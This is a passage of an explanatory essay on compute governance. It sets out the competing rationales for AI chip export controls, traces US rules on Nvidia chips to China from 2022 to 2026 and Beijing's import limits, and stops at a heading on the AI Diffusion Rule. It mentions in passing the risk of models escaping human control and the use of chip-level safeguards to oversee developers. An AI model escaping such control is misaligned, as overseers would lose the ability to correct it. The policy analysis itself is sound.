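# Why actors favour controls on AI chips and computing power, and where their reasons conflict

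## What compute governance is and what different actors want from it

Compute governance is the use of rules about chips, data centres or computing power to influence who develops artificial intelligence (AI) and how. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Both also subsidise chip factories. Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed many other measures, from identity checks on people who rent large amounts of computing power to chips that could help rival states verify compliance with a treaty.

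The people who support these measures often want different things from them. For example, a member of Congress may back a rule that tracks chips to keep advanced AI away from China's army, while a campaigner may back it to help get China and the United States to jointly stop building stronger models. The two will disagree about who should see the tracking data.

### What AI chips do

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit its training data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, much of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens, suit this work, and researchers adopted them for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Large training runs now use tens of thousands of AI chips, linked by fast networking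 so that they work as one machine.

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that training compute for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and developers also spent far more money.

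Running a model for all its users takes more compute than training it. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy may need only a few dozen chips. Rules about large concentrations of chips therefore work much better for regulating the development of a powerful model than for regulating individual uses of it.

### Why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms

A developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues compared these inputs on four properties, and rated compute "high" on all four and no other input "high" on any.

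Compute is detectable because large clusters need cooling plants, building permits and heavy grid connections. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking and cooling. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit for comparing other chips.) *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Satellites might miss smaller clusters. Paper trails also help. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. The same research located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Satellite images also do not show what the chips are computing.

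Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. A chip busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's at the same time. Algorithms and data stop being excludable once somebody publishes them, because anyone can easily copy them. The US government, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is also measurable, unlike a research team's talent. Officials can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second, and write a number into a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such thresholds rely on figures that developers report about themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level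 Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them.

Finally, very few firms make what a frontier chip requires. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, maps the main stages. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading American designers. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic, the part that computes, and packages it with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Nearly all of these companies have their headquarters in the United States or in places friendly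 to it, which largely explains why the US government has written most of the rules.

These advantages may erode. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and some specialised models never needed much. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein folding with superhuman ability. It took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Heim and his colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as extra compute keeps buying extra capability. That is a fair answer for general-purpose models, but it doesn't address small, specialised models that are dangerous.

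### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance under three headings.

Visibility is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, and at what scale. A government can gain it by making cloud companies identify their large customers, by making developers report big training runs, or by keeping a registry of chips.

Allocation means changing who has AI capabilities and which projects get resources. Examples include giving academics free time on public machines and denying chips to a rival. More ambitiously, a government with a very large reserve of chips could speed up or slow down the whole field by releasing or withholding them.

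Enforcement means responding to people who break the rules. Cloud companies can already cut off customers who do. More speculatively, engineers could build chips that connect at high speed to only a limited number of others, which would make very large training runs harder. Risky runs might also require cryptographic consent from several parties to start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

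The paper acknowledges that the headings overlap, since withholding chips from a company that broke a safety rule is both allocation and enforcement. The headings describe what a government can do with compute, but not which goals it should pursue. The nineteen co-authors did not agree on which of their example measures would be desirable. Heim and colleagues list limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing geopolitically as goals that governments already pursue through compute.

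### Eight rationales

A rationale is an actor's goal in supporting a measure. Eight rationales recur in the arguments over AI chips.

| Rationale | Goal | A typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic denial | Keep a rival state, chiefly China, from obtaining advanced compute | Raja Krishnamoorthi, top Democrat on the House committee on China in January 2025 |
| Market spread | Sell American chips widely, so that other countries depend on them and the revenue funds research | Nvidia |
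| Leverage | Trade access to chips for security conditions or diplomatic concessions | US negotiators of the 2025 chip deals with Gulf states |
| Domestic supply | Give a country's own companies first access to scarce chips | American cloud companies that compete with foreign buyers for chips |
| Self-reliance | Restrict foreign chips to build up a domestic chip industry | The Chinese government |
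| Misuse prevention | Stop people from using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or other serious harm | Officials who want cloud companies to verify their customers |
| Safety oversight | Find and supervise developers whose models could cause catastrophe, including by escaping human control | Researchers on AI regulation, such as Heim and colleagues |
| Verified restraint | Let rival states check that each keeps an agreement to limit AI development | Pause AI, a campaign group |

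Some actors state their goal plainly. Krishnamoorthi told the news site Semafor that the Chinese Communist Party wants the best AI chips to modernise its military. Pause AI asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Others have several reasons. The AI developer Anthropic is known for its safety warnings, but its executive Tarun Chhabra explained the company's emphasis on export controls in terms of national advantage. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that hardware is America's edge for the next several years.

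Public statements are imperfect evidence of what an actor wants, and the conditions it will accept or refuse are a better guide. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

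### Four questions for finding a conflict

Measures with different purposes restrict different users' compute. Controls aimed at strategic denial restrict users by nationality. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempted American-headquartered users, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That exemption leaves a gap in safety oversight, since an American developer can lose control of a model too. A self-reliance rule instead restricts a country's own companies by cutting off their access to foreign chips.

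Actors' goals determine which uses of compute they want to control. Strategic denial covers nearly anything a rival might do with a large cluster. Safety oversight mostly concerns training above some compute threshold, while misuse prevention concerns a small share of uses, some of which need little compute. A domestic-supply rule governs only who gets chips first, whatever they use them for.

Compute governance measures differ in who gets the information and the power to stop the activity. This could be a US agency, a cloud company, a safety regulator or an international body, and two measures can look identical on paper until this is specified. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider chips with a built-in processor that can prove or limit how the chip behaves. They warn that if one bloc designed that processor alone,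 it might plant flaws that let it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. One of their remedies is to run everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the outputs differ. An actor that only wanted to deny China chips would have no reason to add this safeguard.

When a restriction can end depends on its purpose. A rule that protects domestic supply is no longer needed once the shortage ends, and Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through 2027. Restrictions used as leverage can be lifted once the other side makes the concession sought. Those meant to build self-reliance can end, at least in theory, when local chips can compete. Strategic denial has no such end point unless the rivalry fades.

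### An invented licence application

Suppose an American company wants to ship 10,000 advanced chips to a data centre in a friendly state that is not a US ally. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. This example is invented, but the department has approved similar sales. In November 2025 it allowed sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

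If the chips are H100s, the order equals about one two-thousandth of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so if the data centre keeps its chips 40% busy, the whole site performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ per second. At that rate, a training run using the whole site would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about a month, and 10²⁶ FLOP after nine or ten months. At around 13 megawatts, the site would also be just big enough for a satellite to find reliably.

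Supporters of each rationale would ask for something different:

| Rationale | Condition on the shipment |
|---|---|
| Strategic denial | No Chinese company may buy or rent the chips; the exporter regularly confirms their location |
| Market spread | Quick approval, few strings and a promise of future supply |
| Leverage | The chips go in batches, each after the host state delivers a concession |
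| Domestic supply | Nothing ships until the seller has filled waiting American orders |
| Self-reliance | The host state, not BIS, sets this one: imports shrink each year as local chips replace them |
| Misuse prevention | The operator checks large customers' identities and cuts off any that prepare attacks |
| Safety oversight | All developers on the site, American ones included, report large training runs, which a safety regulator may halt |
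| Verified restraint | The chips enter a register open to American and Chinese inspectors, on the same terms as chips in both countries |

Many of these conditions can fit in one licence. Location checks do not interfere with customer checks, and an American operator could handle both. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the UAE deal partly on these grounds. According to CEPA, a think tank, he said that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the compute, and that the Emiratis would fund at least as much AI infrastructure in the United States. His case is plausible for conditions about who runs the building and who may log in. Careful drafting cannot reconcile other conditions in the table.

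The aim of spreading American chips abroad conflicts with the aim of using them as leverage. Foreign customers build their systems around American chips if they trust that more will come, but a negotiator needs them to worry that supply might stop. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* urged the United States to use the Gulf states' lack of other suppliers to win concessions. In July 2026 Washington instead let the UAE government and approved companies obtain advanced computing items without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the official reasons were trade, investment and Emirati help against Iran. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, thought it unclear what the United States got in return. The change may have been a fair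 reward for past help, but Washington can now ask for less because a buyer that needs no licence has no reason to make concessions to get one.

Domestic supply can conflict with both of those rationales over delivery dates. If diplomats promised the first batch by June, but American orders for the same chip run into September, the seller must break one condition or the other. This conflict depends on scarcity and would disappear if the memory makers caught up with demand.

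The host state's self-reliance plan conflicts more directly with the aim of market spread. One condition requires chip imports to fall every year, while the seller wants them to rise.

Strategic denial and verified restraint conflict over who can see the register of chip locations. BIS would want to keep the data to itself, since a map of American chips would be useful to Beijing, but a Chinese treaty inspector would need to see that map. Better hardware might reduce the conflict by proving that a data centre obeys the rules while revealing little else. However, Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Hardware also would not settle whether China should have a say over chips that America sold to a third country.

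Safety oversight and strategic denial are easier to combine. BIS could bar Chinese customers and also require American ones to report their training runs. The political risk is that once Chinese customers are barred, supporters of denial will have what they wanted, and safety advocates will have to find new allies for the reporting requirement.

### Agreement on a goal and agreement on a measure

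Actors who support the same measure may have different goals, which show in how they would respond if circumstances changed. Location checks on chips are an example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, as meant to stop smugglers and middlemen from getting American chips to adversaries, above all China, which is a goal of strategic denial. But location verification is also among the next measures that AI safety advocates hope to ask for, according to a secondhand account in Astral Codex Ten. If China accepted inspections and a cap on training runs, supporters of verified restraint would open the location data to Chinese inspectors and might well let some chips reach China, while supporters of denial would do neither.

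Some proposals depend on this kind of partial agreement. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to build a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips on top of existing export controls. He acknowledges that the chip-producing states joined those controls because they worried about Chinese capabilities and because of the politics of their alliances with Washington. The controls give his regime a working start, although their members joined for other reasons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) relies on similar agreement about security modules inside chips. Manufacturers would prefer one international standard to several, and governments with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. The two sides would not need to share a goal, and the arrangement would hold as long as a single standard stayed cheaper and the governments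 still wanted controls.

People who share a goal can also disagree about how to achieve it. The Trump administration partly justified its Gulf deals by saying that China would sell AI chips to the region if the United States did not. Just Security doubted that China could export nearly as many chips as the United States. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favours building more compute with Gulf partners to outscale China, while an analyst who spoke to The Cipher Brief feared that the same data centres could give China a back door to advanced chips. All of them want the United States to stay ahead. Two officials with that aim could disagree about the 10,000-chip licence because they differ on how many chips Huawei can export or how well an operator can screen its customers, and evidence could settle both questions.

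## US chip controls on China: denying technology or keeping the market

Until October 2022, the United States mostly kept advanced chips from particular Chinese organisations, such as Huawei. That month it began to withhold them from the whole country. It tightened the rules in 2023, but since 2025 it has let Nvidia sell China some restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue. Officials on both sides say they want America to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China helps. Much of their disagreement is over how soon AI will be powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

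### The October 2022 rules

The main rule, which BIS announced on 7 October 2022, required exporters to get a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contained them, or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to supply factories in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or comparably advanced memory. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. The rule also applied to foreign companies. BIS claimed authority over the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, for example, because TSMC uses American equipment.

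A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. BIS calculated processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Chips in large training runs must constantly share results, so slow links waste a lot of time.

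The whole rule took effect within two weeks, and companies complained about the short notice. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

### Nvidia's redesigns and the 2023 revision

Nvidia kept selling to China with the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 790,000 of these chips in China from before BIS banned them.

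BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It believed such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The revision replaced the link-speed test with three criteria: the arithmetic score, that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

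CSET infers that officials wanted to lower the limit from 4,800 to 1,600 so that buyers could not replace a few strong chips with many weaker ones. The lower limit alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards. Dividing a chip's score by its area gives its density, which separates new designs from old ones because newer factories fit more computing into the same space. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips, and gaming chips that scored at least 4,800, needed only an expedited licence to go to China.

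Nvidia designed around these limits as well. Its H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Chips of that density needed a licence, even an expedited one, only if they scored 2,400 or more. The revised rules did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models.

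The 2023 revision also extended the controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere, so that Alibaba could not buy H100s through a Saudi subsidiary. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

| Nvidia chip | What US rules required for sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | From October 2022, a licence that BIS would normally refuse |
| A800, H800 | No licence at first; from late 2023, the same treatment as the A100 and H100 |
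| RTX 4090 (gaming) | From late 2023, an expedited licence |
| H20 | No licence until April 2025; from August 2025, a licence and 15% of revenue |
| H200 | Barred until December 2025; from January 2026, case-by-case licences and a 25% tariff |
| B300 | Barred as of October 2026 |

### Military risk and the largest possible lead

BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it said China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations faster and surveil its citizens. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The 2023 revision cited more specific concerns, such as automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic missiles and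 cyberattacks.

Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set a broader goal. He said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS used the same phrase in its public briefing on the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Another law firm, Covington (2022), called the approach "technology containment". In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the historian Chris Miller similarly says the "real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

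Both goals are forms of strategic denial, but they call for different rules. An official worried only about weapons could in principle allow chip sales to a Chinese shopping website and check that the army did not use the chips. An official who wanted the largest possible lead would refuse, because the website's owner might also train some of China's best models. The 2022 rules barred sales to both military and civilian buyers. The usual defence is that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the army draw on private companies, so chips sold to a civilian company may end up in military use. This is a good reason for caution, but the broad ban also meant that officials did not have to choose between the two goals until the US government considered allowing sales under conditions.

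### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which halted sales. It reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The next concession was much larger. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 performs almost seven times as many operations per second as the H20. In January 2026 BIS moved the chip from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. According to Brookings, the main conditions were that exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, and that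 sellers had to check their customers to prevent military use. The government also took 25%, this time through a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Some commentators consider this an illegal charge for a licence.

These conditions suit the narrower military goal. Customer checks can help keep chips from a weapons laboratory, but they do nothing to preserve a lead over Alibaba. Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and told *The New York Times*, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

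By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The fullest figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which accompanied licence records that the committee's chairman published on 19 November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. If each approved chip were as powerful as an H100, together they would equal about 4% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

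The approvals are hard to defend even if the goal is only to keep chips from China's military. All four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The list does not itself forbid exports, and customer checks might still keep the chips from the military. But by approving these buyers, the administration has in effect rejected the argument that selling chips to civilian buyers in China also supplies its military.

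The coalition behind the 2022 rules has therefore split, but not along party lines. Mast, a Republican like Trump, wrote the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block such sales.

### The case for selling and the case for refusing

Supporters of denial argue that Chinese labs have capable engineers and plenty of electricity but not enough good chips, so every H200 sold to them eases their worst shortage. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, most of them weaker. On this view, the sales give up an existing American advantage for a modest amount of money.

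Nvidia and David Sacks, the Trump adviser who defended the Gulf chip deals, argue for keeping American chips in the Chinese market. Sacks said in 2025 that America should not hand Huawei that whole market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a weaker chip. Switching is costly for developers who write software for Nvidia's chips, and each sale Nvidia loses gives Huawei money and experience. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the controls cut the company's share of China's AI data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing, Reuters reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia still calls the curbs "outdated", according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

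The argument about Huawei is stronger than the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, while its worldwide revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $57 billion. China could buy far more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which US rules still allow, for more than $35 billion, but Nvidia has told partners to expect perhaps 5% to 10% of what they asked for. The card is meant for powerful desktop computers, but the companies presumably want many of them for data centres, which suggests that the distinction between data-centre chips and other chips is weak.

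### Why Beijing limits purchases

The Chinese government wants its companies to have computing power without depending on a country that may cut them off. In 2025 the US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again three months later and then took a share of the revenue. China's internet regulator also raised security concerns. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, which Nvidia denied, and pointed to American proposals to build tracking into exported chips. Limits on imports also guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while their chips are still worse than the imported ones.

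Beijing has not banned the H200 outright. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities to train models, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors to run the models afterwards. Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

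By November about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, two anonymous sources told Reuters in a report that AsiaOne republished. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the price of an H200 server in China a year earlier, roughly $35,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 70,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales, or the sources overstated the number.

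On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

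Beijing's policy is awkward for both American camps. It lets in Nvidia chips for training, the use that supporters of denial most want to prevent. It reserves running models for Chinese chips, although this is where a company with hundreds of millions of users needs the most hardware and where Nvidia would earn the most. Developers also have to make their software work on both kinds of chip, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia later. If Chinese chips eventually become good enough to replace Nvidia's, Nvidia will lose the market and Washington will no longer be able to hold China back by withholding chips.

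In the short run, though, China's import limits have helped supporters of denial by keeping out hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS was willing to let through. The limits do more damage to the case for keeping the Chinese market, which assumes that China will come to depend on American chips if America offers them. Beijing has so far not let this happen. Nvidia could fairly reply that Beijing would be less wary if Washington had never imposed the controls.

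### How soon AI becomes decisive

Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right chip policy depends on whether AI will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or level off for a long time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at all mental tasks. If superintelligence is close, they think, the first country to build it will have something that others can't quickly copy, and the United States should tighten controls at every stage of chip production.

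Whether refusing to sell chips to China helps the US depends partly on when AI becomes decisive, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the refusal keeps Chinese labs two years behind instead of one, but also wins Huawei enough customers to match Nvidia in 2032 instead of 2036. If AI becomes decisive in 2028, the refusal has doubled America's lead, and Huawei's later success hardly matters. If AI becomes decisive in 2034, American labs face rivals with chips as good as their own, and Nvidia has also lost its Chinese customers. The second outcome assumes that American sales would have delayed Huawei by four years. Given Beijing's import limits, the delay may be close to zero, in which case refusing to sell does the US little harm even if AI progress is slow.

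The Brookings article accepts Sullivan and Feldman's framing and expects slow progress. It said in February 2026 that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some benchmarks and "no dramatic breakthroughs". It argued that models had become nearly interchangeable and that future gains would come from useful applications. It concluded that, without superintelligence to race for, strict controls would only shut American companies out of the world's biggest chip market. Sacks has reasoned similarly, writing in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off had turned out wrong.

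The evidence since February has gone against this premise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve every environment in it and the best models scored under 1%. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (*The New York Times*, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, a conjecture on which many results in computer science relied. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

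Fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. But Brookings's argument for looser controls relied partly on AI progress levelling off, and these weaknesses do not show that it has. The argument now has to rest on Brookings's other claims, that the controls do not work well and that they help Chinese chipmakers.

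Harithas raises a different problem with timing. He thinks the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single lab to match the American leaders, not how many it has in total. He estimates that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace up to 300,000 or 500,000. The controls would hold China back only when one model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. If he is right, denial would do the least good if superintelligence were only a year or two away, which is the case where Sullivan and Feldman most want denial.

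### Has denial slowed China?

The largest data centres offer a partial check on that estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American one's computing capacity. The constraint was chips, not electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. So China does not seem to have gathered chips on the scale that Harithas thought possible. But he also warned that China might hide large clusters inside industrial sites or train one model across several data centres, both of which a comparison of two known buildings would miss.

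Huawei chips are probably scarce more because of the limits on chipmaking equipment than because of the limits on chips. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but a ban on advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. A government could therefore allow H200 sales and still hold back China's chip industry, which has roughly been American policy since January 2026.

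Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. Harithas projected 1.9 million Huawei Ascend AI chips over 2024 and 2025 together, while Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. The gap is too large for the different periods to explain. Huawei's chips are in use, however. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

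There are other signs that Chinese companies are short of compute. In October 2026 sellers in mainland China asked more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before, though Beijing's limits must account for part of the increase. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

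Yet Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted an American official who said that Washington saw distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) as the main reason for China's gains. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

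If distillation explains most of Chinese labs' gains, those labs are following American ones and would struggle to overtake them, so the chip controls may be working better than the performance of Chinese models suggests. If the gains come mostly from more efficient training, the controls have delayed Chinese labs less. Either way, refusing to sell more chips would not stop a lab from copying a model it can already query over the internet.

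### Whether compute measures military danger

All of this evidence concerns the size of America's lead. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) instead attack the military justification for the controls, disputing the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it. They note that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia modules roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Work by Chinese-origin researchers has taken the same approach. A dataset called Zhousidun is used to train a model that finds radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. BIS cited automatic target recognition as one of the reasons for the 2023 rules, but no chip control would prevent target recognition that needs so little compute.

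They also argue that the controls were easy to trade away because their military goal was vague. Washington never defined the "weaponization" it wanted to prevent, so nobody had to show that selling H200s would not contribute to it. The debate became a negotiation over revenue and competitiveness. The 15% and 25% payments support this reading, since neither reduces a chip's military usefulness.

Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that, although small models can recognise a ship, planning a cyberattack or helping to design a weapon takes broader ability, which still comes mostly from developers with the most chips. Gupta and Reddie note that DeepSeek trained a leading model on chips that complied with the export rules, but those chips, H800s, were legal only because the 2022 limits had a gap. The example suggests that BIS set its limits badly at first, and is weaker evidence on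 whether limits on compute can work.

Gupta and Reddie would rather have the government test what AI systems can do, using benchmarks that cover data and algorithms as well as compute. Such tests could show which finished models are dangerous, but an export official has to approve or block the sale of a chip before anyone has trained a model on it.

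## The AI Diffusion Rule: chip exports as leverage over third countries

The controls on China left open how many advanced chips the United States should sell to everyone else. Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not import, and American officials worried that spies could steal models from data centres in friendly countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but exempted close allies and capped sales to most others. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

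### Control, diffusion or leverage

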